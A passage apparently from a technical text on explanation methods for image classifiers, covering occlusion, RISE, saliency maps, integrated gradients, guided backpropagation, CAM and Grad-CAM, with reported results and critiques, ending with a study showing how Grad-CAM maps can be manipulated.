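The first term keeps the blurred area small and the second pushes the class probability down. Since the mask can blur both wheels at once, the method can find features that substitute for each other. But the optimizer can also exploit the network's weaknesses. In one photograph, an early version of the mask added sharp artificial patterns to the sky instead of removing the pole, as it should have. Fong and Vedaldi therefore made the masks smooth and coarse, and shifted them slightly at random during optimization.

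For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi checked this by blurring each object by hand, and blurring the spoon had the larger effect. They suggest that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars.

The learned masks did better than plain occlusion in one test and worse in another. When Fong and Vedaldi used the maps to draw boxes around objects, the masks had an error of 43.1% at their best setting, compared with 48.6% for occlusion. But in a test of whether the map's highest point lies on the object, occlusion was right 44.5% of the time and the masks 37.5%.

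RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), hides many regions at once and at random. It switches each cell of a 7 by 7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid to a mask with soft edges, and darkens the image accordingly. After N masks, the importance of a pixel u is

S(u) = 1/(N × E[M]) × Σᵢ P(c | x darkened by Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(u)

where Mᵢ(u) is the brightness that mask i leaves at the pixel and E[M] is its average. This is roughly the average class probability when the pixel is visible. In the example with the two wheels, the average is 1 when a given wheel is visible and 0.75 when an irrelevant pixel is visible, so both wheels stand out.

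Petsiuk and colleagues compared the methods by deleting pixels in order of importance and measuring the area under the resulting probability curve, where a lower area is better. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 and a sliding square scored 0.142. The comparison has the same weakness as the grey square, since deleting pixels also produces unnatural images.

| Method | What replaces the hidden region | What it hides at once | Computation per image |
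|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion sensitivity | Uniform grey | One square | 441 passes for a 64-pixel square and a step of 8 |
| Prediction difference analysis | Sampled plausible content | One small window | 20 to 70 minutes |
| Meaningful perturbation | Blur | A region found by optimization | About 300 optimization steps |
| RISE | Black, with soft edges | About half the image, at random | 4,000 to 8,000 passes |

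### Occlusion in current research

Plain occlusion remains in use in medicine and biology, partly because it works with any model whose output can be read. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* moves a grey 28-pixel square over photographs of skin in steps of 14 pixels, which takes 225 passes. *Explainable artificial intelligence-based classification of asthma and COPD* moves a cube through three-dimensional lung scans, and *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) sets short stretches of brain recordings to zero. The earlier problems remain, and according to the survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, occlusion is limited where connections between brain regions matter, because it covers only one neighbourhood at a time.

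### How much do classifiers rely on the background?

Answering Zeiler and Fergus's original question takes many more than three images. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, tested AlexNet on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Its top prediction was correct for 58.2% of the full images, 50.7% when they cropped the image to the object, and 3.8% when they blacked out the object's bounding box, compared with 0.1% by chance. AlexNet therefore relied mostly on the object, as Zeiler and Fergus had concluded for their similar network.

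The 3.8% may be too low, because the network had not seen large black boxes in training. A copy of AlexNet that Zhu and colleagues trained only on backgrounds with these boxes reached 14.4%. They also merged the categories into 127 broader ones and compared the networks with people. From the background alone, people were right 18.4% of the time and the network 41.7%. With only the object visible, people were right 81.3% of the time and the network 75.3%.

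Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, avoided the black boxes by cutting out objects and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They compared backgrounds from the object's own class with backgrounds from random classes. Both sets contain the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy should come from the background's content. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 82.3% with same-class backgrounds to 76.3% with random-class ones, and the drop ranged from 6 to 14 points across five networks trained on ImageNet. Deliberately chosen backgrounds misled classifiers far more often. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a classifier name the background's class. More accurate networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but a wrong background misled them less.

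Newer models still depend on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 of them, including convnets and transformers. Placing objects on a neutral background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points. When the researchers pasted objects into other scenes, accuracy fell a further 9 to 19 points from the most closely related scenes to the least related.

Using a larger model does not reliably fix this problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, examined 194 models that match images with text. In one test, the models had to identify the type of a car when both the background and a nearby object could be misleading, such as a country car beside a traffic light in a city. Accuracy on the hardest combination had almost no correlation with model size (0.05). The training data mattered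 more. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on that combination, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size.

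## Saliency maps and guided backpropagation

In December 2013, a month after Zeiler and Fergus posted their paper, Simonyan and colleagues at Oxford described the saliency map, which shows how strongly a class score changes with each pixel. Computing a saliency map takes one forward and one backward pass, while an occlusion map takes hundreds of forward passes.

### From a linear model to a saliency map

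The derivation starts with a classifier that is simple enough to read directly. Suppose the score of a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

S(I) = w · I + b

Here I is the image written as a list of numbers, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. If a pixel has a weight of 4, raising its value by 1 raises the score by 4. If the weight is −4, the score falls by 4, and if it is near zero, the score barely changes. The absolute value of the weight therefore ranks the pixels by their influence on the score.

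The score of a convnet is not a weighted sum, but for images very close to a given photograph I₀ it behaves almost like one. The first-order Taylor expansion makes this precise:

S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Each pixel's weight is the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel, which backpropagation computes when it is carried from the score all the way back to the image. Unlike the weights of a linear model, these weights differ from one photograph to the next.

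A colour image has three derivatives at each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the one with the largest magnitude:

M(i, j) = max over colours k of |w(i, j, k)|

A pixel's saliency is the largest absolute value among its derivatives for red, green and blue, so a pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4 gets a saliency of 0.9. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman computed maps for ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph and averaged them.

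Taking the magnitude of the gradient discards its sign, which is useful when the sign depends mostly on the colours in the picture. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a ball. Brightening a dark ball on a bright background lowers the score for "ball", while brightening a white ball on a dark background raises it. However, the sign is informative for handwritten digits that are always white.

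Simonyan and colleagues acknowledged that the idea was older. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues had proposed using the gradient of a class probability to explain any classifier's individual decisions. They kept the gradient's signs, so for a handwritten 2, their explanation showed which strokes to add to turn it into an 8.

They also trained a model to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures. Ranking the substructures by average gradient put nine of the ten that chemists already knew to cause mutations near the top, and all five known to counteract them near the bottom. This was a stronger test than most saliency maps of photographs received, because the right answer was known in advance.

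A saliency map shows where a small change in a pixel's value would most affect the score, not how much each pixel contributed to it. In the linear model, a pixel with a weight of 4 and a value of 0 adds nothing to the score but has high saliency. For this reason, some later methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value.

Using raw class scores causes a further problem. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same quantity, such as ten times the brightness of the top left pixel, to all 1,000 scores leaves every probability unchanged but makes that pixel stand out in the saliency map of every class. Two networks that give the same probabilities for every image could therefore have completely different maps.

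Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the maps of ordinary networks usually highlight the object because the scores also capture, as a side effect of training, what images of each class look like. When they trained a network to strengthen this property, its gradient maps became more structured, but its accuracy on a set of small photographs fell from 78.0% to 72.2%.

### Finding objects without boxes

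Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in the 2013 ImageNet contest, which had a task that required a box around the object as well as a label. Their convnet had learned only from labels. To get from a saliency map to a box, they used GraphCut, an existing program that separates an object from its background by colour:

1. Take the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as samples of the object, and the 30% with the lowest as samples of the background.
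2. Fit a model of the colours in each sample.
3. Let GraphCut assign every pixel in the image to the object or the background.
4. Keep the largest connected piece of the object and draw a box around it.

They repeated this for each of the network's five highest-scoring classes. They needed the colour step because a saliency map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as an animal's head.

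The method had a top-5 error of 46.4%. ImageNet's official results list only one other team in the task, from New York University, which won with an error of 29.9%. That team trained its network on boxes as well as labels. The result therefore shows that a network trained only on labels has useful information about where objects are, though much less than one trained to locate them.

Simonyan and colleagues also compared the result with their own 2012 entry, which was trained on bounding boxes and had an error of 50.0% on the same data. The comparison favours the saliency maps because an answer counts only if both the label and the box are right, and the convnet was much better at labels than the 2012 system. The group's convnet missed the right label for 17.7% of the test images. If the localization entry used this network, its boxes were right for about 65% of the images that it labelled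 correctly. The 2012 entry used hand-designed features, and no such system had a labelling error below 26.2% that year. Its boxes must therefore have been right for at least 68% of the images that it labelled correctly, so the improvement probably came from the classifier.

The accuracy of the bounding boxes is also partly due to GraphCut. Simonyan and colleagues did not report how well GraphCut would do from a starting point cruder than the saliency map, such as the pixels in the middle of the photograph, where objects often are.

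### Why the maps look noisy

A typical saliency map has bright specks clustered around the object and scattered over the background. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the method but warns that the raw maps tend to be noisy. The noise has several possible explanations, and more than one may be right. The simplest is that the maps are accurate and the network depends on scattered pixels, which Smilkov and colleagues could not rule out.

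Another explanation is saturation, which occurs when a feature has already had its full effect on the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output to 0. Baehrens and colleagues had already noted that their method gives no meaningful explanation in flat regions.

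*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a case of saturation with two inputs, either of which is enough to produce the full output. When both are present, both gradients are zero. Occlusion has the same problem with the two wheels of a car. Saturation explains why important parts of an object can be dark in a saliency map, but it doesn't directly explain the specks.

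A better explanation for the specks is that gradients in deep ReLU networks can change abruptly between almost identical inputs. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) took randomly weighted networks whose input was a single number and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

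Each ReLU is either on or off, and the gradient adds up the paths that run only through neurons that are on. Two inputs share fewer of these paths as the network gets deeper. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that, for typical inputs to a fully connected network, the correlation between gradients halves with every layer. After ten layers it is about 0.001. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, which have connections that skip layers.

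The proof applies only to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the effect. But Smilkov and colleagues saw something similar in a trained ImageNet classifier. They gradually changed a photograph, too little for people to notice or for the network's label to change, yet the derivatives at a single pixel fluctuated strongly.

Max pooling also adds noise because it sends the backward signal to only one position in each region, leaving a fine checkerboard pattern. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that fine detail in the gradients rose sharply at each max pooling step in both a trained and an untrained ResNet-50. Average pooling, which spreads the signal evenly, produced less of this detail.

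With its fine detail filtered out, the gradient predicted small changes in the network's output almost as well as before. Filtering also improved the maps' scores in tests that delete or insert pixels in order of importance. Much of the speckle therefore seems to come from the network's architecture and to carry little information about what the network learned.

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) complained that nobody had rigorously verified the usual explanations for the noise. They replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with random pixels and trained a convnet on these images. The corner could not help with classification, but the saliency maps still highlighted it.

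The gradient is a correct derivative, so a bright corner means that the score responds to those pixels. Kim and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the maps can be untruthful. Their experiment shows that a network can be sensitive to pixels that are useless for the task. This fits their explanation that networks do not filter out irrelevant features, so these features pass through the ReLUs and keep some influence on the score.

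It is still uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of a model or a weakness of the method, according to the 2025 paper *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*.

### SmoothGrad and integrated gradients

If gradients fluctuate between nearly identical images, an average over several such images should be more stable. SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to the photograph n times and averages the gradients:

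SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σᵢ ∂S/∂x at x + εᵢ

where each εᵢ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise. The best-looking maps came from noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. More than 50 samples made little visible difference, so a map takes about 50 backward passes instead of one.

The average of several functions' gradients is the gradient of their average. With enough samples, SmoothGrad therefore gives the gradient of a smoothed score, which averages each image's score with those of its noisy neighbours. The smoothed score is easier to visualize, but it differs slightly from the score the network used to classify the photograph.

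Smilkov and colleagues compared methods by eye on 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps. They called their explanation a conjecture and said the sharpening might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) reports that noise in a convnet's input also shifts the patterns in the map sideways. If so, simply averaging the maps would blur those patterns.

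Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation. It starts from a baseline image x′, usually black, and brightens it in small steps until it becomes the photograph x. The method averages the gradient over all the steps and multiplies it by the total change in the pixel:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

where F is the network's output for the class. In the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives 1, which is exactly how much the output rose. With two inputs that can each produce the full output, both get 0.5.

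The values for all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral, and users can check completeness to see whether they have taken enough steps.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method with axioms because they did not trust the available experiments, which often can't show whether the network or the map is at fault when a map highlights something odd. One axiom requires that if an input and the baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero value. Plain gradients fail this requirement, as the saturation example shows.

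The result of integrated gradients depends on the baseline, which the axioms do not determine. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give identical outputs for handwritten digits, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Integrated gradients gave different maps for the two networks when the baseline was all zeros, but the same maps when the baseline was a black image for both. The plain gradients of the two networks also agreed.

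With a black baseline, black pixels do not change along the path, so they always get zero, and the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Multiplying by pixel values also copies edges from the photograph into the map, which, as Smilkov and colleagues noted, makes it hard to tell how much of the map's sharpness comes from the network.

### Three rules for the ReLU

The deconvnet and guided backpropagation change the backward pass at a single type of operation, whereas SmoothGrad and integrated gradients combine many true gradients.

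Simonyan and colleagues compared the deconvnet with backpropagation layer by layer and found that the two differ only at the ReLU. At a convolutional layer, both apply the flipped filters to the signal from the layer above. At a max pooling layer, both send the signal to the position that held the largest value. At a ReLU, backpropagation blocks the signal where the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass, while the deconvnet blocks it where the backward signal itself is negative.

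This makes the deconvnet much less exotic than its name suggests.

Guided backpropagation passes the signal back through a ReLU only where the ReLU's input and the signal are both positive. The table shows the result at four neurons.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU on the way up | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal from above on the way down | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
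| Gradient passes | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Deconvnet passes | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the gradient row contains true derivatives, which is easy to check by changing the inputs slightly. If the input of neuron 2 rises from −1 to −0.99, the ReLU still outputs zero and the score stays the same. The derivative is therefore 0, but the deconvnet passes 0.7. If the input of neuron 3 rises from 3 to 3.01, the ReLU's output rises by 0.01 and the score falls by 0.004. The derivative is −0.4, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both pass 0.

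The errors accumulate on the way to the pixels because positive and negative signals no longer cancel. Suppose a pixel feeds two active neurons, each through a weight of 1. One neuron raises the score by 0.5 for each unit of activation, and the other lowers it by 0.5. Changing the pixel slightly doesn't change the score, so its true gradient is 0. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signal and gives the pixel 0.5. The method can highlight pixels that have no effect on the score. As Shrikumar and colleagues noted, it can also miss pixels that lower the score.

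Kim and colleagues later generalized guided backpropagation in a method called Rectified Gradient. It multiplies each neuron's activation by the signal passed back from the layer above, and passes the signal on only if the product exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, the method is the same as guided backpropagation. Higher thresholds leave fewer highlighted pixels, so the image depends partly on a setting that is not part of the network.

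### A network without pooling

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues developed guided backpropagation while studying which parts of a convnet are necessary (*Striving for Simplicity*, 2014). They suspected that max pooling was unnecessary, so they replaced each pooling step with a convolutional layer with a stride of 2, which also halves the width and height of the feature maps. The resulting all-convolutional network has no fully connected layers either.

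| Version of the network | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| With max pooling | 9.74% |
| Pooling removed, larger stride in the layer before | 10.19% |
| Pooling replaced by a convolutional layer | 9.08% |
| Pooling kept and a convolutional layer added | 9.31% |

The last row is a control for size, since the replacement layers add weights. It shows that part of the improvement over the first row came from the extra layers, but the network without pooling still did at least as well as the control. On ImageNet, a larger version had a top-1 error of 41.2%, close to AlexNet's 40.7%, with about a sixth as many weights.

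Springenberg and colleagues then tried to visualize the ImageNet network with the deconvnet. The network has no max pooling and therefore no switches, so the backward pass doesn't depend on the input image and the deconvnet can only produce one fixed pattern for each unit. This worked well for the first three layers, and the patterns showed that edge detectors appear in the third layer rather than, as usual, in the first. The patterns for higher layers had no recognizable structure.

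"Striving for Simplicity" explains that units in higher layers respond to many different-looking images, so no single pattern can represent what activates them, and a useful picture has to start from a particular photograph. Guided backpropagation gets information about the photograph from the ReLUs, using the record of which neurons were on during the forward pass in place of the pooling switches. It also blocks negative signals during the backward pass, which removes the influence of neurons that lower the activation of the chosen unit.

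### Judging the pictures by eye

Springenberg and colleagues needed pooling switches to compare guided backpropagation fairly with the deconvnet, so they replaced the strides in their trained all-convolutional network with 2 by 2 max pooling. They then visualized the strongest activation in the last convolutional layer and in the layer just before the softmax, using plain backpropagation, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation.

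Guided backpropagation gave clear pictures with or without switches, but the deconvnet failed completely without them. Springenberg and colleagues recognized that adding pooling after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a version of AlexNet trained with max pooling. Guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures.

The evidence that guided backpropagation gives "cleaner" pictures was a few figures with about four photographs each. Springenberg and colleagues gave no measure of quality and did not test whether the sharper pictures were more faithful to the network. They did state that the method gives an "imputed version" of the gradient.

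Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) reached the same verdict on similar grounds in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They compared the available methods on two photographs and found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest pictures of the features important for classification. They also used it to compare four networks, again on two photographs, and wrote that more accurate networks rely on more sharply focused features. Two photographs are too few to support that conclusion, and the method itself may be responsible for the sharpness.

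Smilkov and colleagues examined 200 images in 2017 and found a more mixed result. Guided backpropagation was still the sharpest method, but it often failed on photographs with a uniform background. It also seemed the worst at separating two objects of different classes in the same photograph, a weakness that other researchers later explained.

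## Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Saliency maps and guided backpropagation carry a signal from the class score through every layer to the pixels, while class activation mapping goes back only to the last convolutional layer. The resulting map is coarse, but it changes clearly with the class, which guided backpropagation images often do not.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the method for convnets with a particular ending. In place of AlexNet's fully connected layers, which mix values from all positions, they used global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to a single number, its average. One linear layer then computes the class scores from the averages. Leaving out the bias, the score of class c is

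S(c) = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

where Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at position (i, j), Z is the number of positions, and wₖ is the weight that connects map k to class c. The order of the two sums doesn't matter. Adding over the feature maps first gives one number for each position:

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j)

This is the class activation map, or CAM. Its average over all positions equals the class score, so each value is that position's contribution to the score. To display the map, a program enlarges it to the photograph's size and overlays it as a heat map. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

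The enlargement is less exact than the formula because it assumes that a cell in the last feature map corresponds to the same place in the photograph. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this assumption "a huge leap of trust". In AlexNet, such a cell's receptive field covers most of the image, but the pixels at the center of that field usually affect the cell most. The assumption therefore works fairly well, though the exact outline of a heat map means little.

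### Localization and the accuracy lost

Zhou and colleagues adapted AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet (a convnet that Google entered in the 2014 contest). They also removed some late layers to make the final maps larger, added a new convolutional layer, and trained the modified networks further on ImageNet's labels. To turn a map into a box, they kept the positions above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. The table gives top-5 errors on the ImageNet validation images.

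| Network | Labelling error, original | Labelling error, adapted | Localization error, saliency map on the original | Localization error, CAM on the adapted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11.3% | 13.2% | 50.6% | 43.0% |
| VGG | 11.4% | 12.2% | 51.5% | 45.1% |
| AlexNet | 19.5% | 26.3% | 52.6% | 52.2% |
| AlexNet, adapted with two more convolutional layers | 19.5% | 20.9% | 52.6% | 49.5% |

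CAM located objects better than saliency maps on every network, even though a wrong label counts as a localization error and the networks adapted for CAM mislabelled more images. The adaptation reduced labelling accuracy slightly for VGG but seriously for AlexNet, whose top prediction was wrong on 51.1% of images instead of 42.6%. Adding two convolutional layers to AlexNet recovered most of the lost accuracy.

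The size of the final maps made a large difference to localization. GoogLeNet already ended in global average pooling, so Zhou and colleagues could compute class activation maps for it without changing the network. Its maps were only 7 by 7, and its localization error was 49.3%. The adapted version, with 14 by 14 maps, labelled images less accurately but located objects much better.

On the test images, the adapted GoogLeNet had a localization error of 42.9%, or 37.1% with a more elaborate rule for choosing bounding boxes. Zhou and colleagues called the lower figure remarkably close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained on boxes, but AlexNet is an older network than GoogLeNet. A GoogLeNet trained on boxes had an error of 26.7%, more than 10 points below the 37.1% achieved with labels alone.

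They also chose the more elaborate rule because it helped on validation images, for which they had the correct boxes. Later work on the problem made heavier use of such boxes. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) compared methods under a common protocol and found the five most recent not much better than CAM. All of them did worse than a network trained on the few boxes that researchers had been using to tune the methods' settings.

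The boxes still improved classification. On photographs of 200 bird species, cropping each image to the box from the class activation map raised accuracy from 63.0% to 67.8%. Using boxes drawn by people raised it to 70.5%.

### Grad-CAM

CAM needs a network with the right ending, and adapting one costs training time and some accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this requirement by using gradients to find the weights. Their method works with almost any convnet, in four steps:

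1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every value in those maps.
3. Average the gradient over each map to get that map's weight.
4. Add up the weighted maps and apply a ReLU.

In symbols,

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S(c)/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

The weight αₖ is large if slightly strengthening the whole feature map would raise the class score quickly. The final ReLU removes positions that count against the class, which often belong to other objects. Grad-CAM failed to locate the object of the top class in 59.7% of images with the ReLU and 75.0% without it.

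Here is an example with two feature maps of 2 by 2 values.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Gradient for map 1 (average 1) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient for map 2 (average −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 × map 1 − 1 × map 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| Grad-CAM, after the ReLU | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

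Map 1 supports the class and map 2 counts against it, so Grad-CAM highlights the left side of the image.

In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM gives the same result as CAM except for a constant factor and the ReLU. Differentiating the formula for S(c) shows that every value in map k has the same gradient, wₖ/Z. The average gradient is therefore also wₖ/Z, and the weighted sum is the class activation map divided by Z. Rescaling the map for display removes this factor. For example, with four positions and weights of 4 and −4, the gradients would be 1 throughout the first map and −1 throughout the second. CAM would give 16, −8, 16 and −8, which is four times the weighted sum in the table.

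Grad-CAM can also use scores that don't belong to a class, and Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to networks that write captions or answer questions about images. When asked for the colour of a fire hydrant, one network answered "red". The map for that answer covered the hydrant's red body, and the map for "yellow" covered its yellow cap.

For localization, Selvaraju and colleagues used an unmodified VGG network and drew boxes in nearly the same way as Zhou and colleagues.

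| Method | Top-1 localization error | Top-5 localization error | Top-1 labelling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, original VGG | 61.1% | 51.5% | 30.4% |
| Grad-CAM, original VGG | 56.5% | 46.4% | 30.4% |
| CAM, adapted VGG | 57.2% | 45.1% | 33.4% |

CAM has a lower top-5 localization error than Grad-CAM, although Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that Grad-CAM outperforms previous methods on this task. Grad-CAM has a slightly lower top-1 error because the unmodified network it uses classifies images more accurately. Among images whose first label was right, Grad-CAM's box was right about 62% of the time and CAM's about 64%. Grad-CAM's advantage is that its boxes are nearly as accurate as CAM's without any change to the network.

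### Guided Grad-CAM and the human studies

A Grad-CAM map can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat, but not that it lies in the stripes. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore enlarged the map to the size of the photograph and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation image. In the resulting image, called Guided Grad-CAM, the map determines which region is visible and guided backpropagation supplies the detail. Any doubts about what that detail means also apply to Guided Grad-CAM, which does worse than Grad-CAM in later tests that replace the network's weights.

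The researchers tested the pictures on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The first study measured whether people could tell which class a picture explains. The researchers chose photographs with objects from exactly two categories, such as a person and a horse, from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection with 20 categories. They made a picture for each category with each of four methods, covering 90 pairs of image and category. Nine of the study's 43 workers looked at each picture and said which of the two categories it showed.

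Workers identified the right category 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.3% with the deconvnet and 44.4% with guided backpropagation. Guessing between two categories would give 50%, so guided backpropagation did not help, even though its pictures were more attractive.

The second study, on trust, compared AlexNet with VGG, which was clearly more accurate on the same photographs. It used only images that both networks had labelled correctly. For each image, 54 workers saw a visualization from each network and rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to 2 (clearly VGG). The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

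Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that their pictures help people trust the better network. Participants did favour that network, but most of the effect also appeared with guided backpropagation, which had just failed to show people which class was being explained. The better network, VGG, may simply produce neater pictures because of its architecture. Comparing two networks with the same architecture but different accuracy would have tested this.

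They also compared the maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.25 for Grad-CAM, 0.26 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.21 for CAM and 0.17 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM's correlation is higher than those of the older methods, but all four are low.

In the most convincing demonstration, a Grad-CAM map led researchers to correct a bias in their training data. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG to tell doctors from nurses using 250 images of each from a search engine. The model classified 82% of a more balanced test set correctly, but Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training data, 78% of the images of doctors showed men and 93% of the images of nurses showed women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, and accuracy rose to 90%. Counting the men and women would also have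 revealed the imbalance, but only if someone had thought to check for it.

### Highlighting places the network did not use

Grad-CAM's maps are coarse because they have the resolution of the network's last feature maps. In VGG, these have 14 by 14 positions, each corresponding to a square of 16 by 16 pixels, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles. Earlier layers have finer maps, but Grad-CAM locates objects less accurately when it uses them.

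The averaging step can cause a worse error. In the example above, the gradient for map 1 is 3 at the top left and 0 at the bottom left, so the strong activation at the bottom left contributes nothing to the score. Grad-CAM still gives both positions the same value of 4 because it averages the gradient.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed to skip the averaging and multiply each activation by its own gradient:

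H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂S(c)/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j)

In the example, HiResCAM gives 12, −2, 0 and −2, so only the top left position is positive. If a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the gradients are that layer's weights. The HiResCAM values then add up to the class score, apart from the bias, so each value is exactly what its position contributed to the score.

The proof does not cover networks such as AlexNet and VGG, which end in three fully connected layers. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map at the last convolutional layer of GoogLeNet and most ResNets, which end in global average pooling and one linear layer. The problem therefore affects fewer networks than the paper's title suggests, but they include the VGG network on which Selvaraju and colleagues ran most of their tests.

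Draelos and Carin also asked 42 workers to compare the two kinds of map on 250 image-class pairs. For most classes, the workers found the Grad-CAM maps bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. Draelos and Carin argue that these results are not evidence of faithfulness. If a network recognizes trains by their tracks, a faithful map should highlight the tracks and will overlap poorly with the train. The same argument applies to the ImageNet localization results, which measure whether a map finds the object, not whether it shows what the network used.

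In a medical example from the HiResCAM paper, a network looked for lung abnormalities in chest scans. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, which would have led a doctor to think the network was using the wrong organ.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the problem directly. They built a version of VGG with all the weights from the lower part of its last feature maps fixed at zero, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network still reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, and Grad-CAM still highlighted objects in those rows. This happens because the convolutional layers respond to an object wherever it is, and Grad-CAM, like most of its later variants, gives each feature map a single weight.

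### Making Grad-CAM show a chosen picture

Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, showed that someone with access to a network can make Grad-CAM display almost anything. They added a feature map to the 512 in VGG's last convolutional layer. The new map contained a smiley face with very large values, whatever the photograph. They gave it large weights in the next layer, so that its gradient was also large and it dominated the Grad-CAM map. They then lowered that layer's biases to cancel exactly what the smiley face added.

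The additions cancelled out, so the class scores stayed the same. Accuracy stayed at 71.59%, but Grad-CAM now showed a smiley face for every image. Another version, which would be hard to discover by looking at examples, gave normal maps unless the photograph contained a certain sticker, in which case the map highlighted the sticker.

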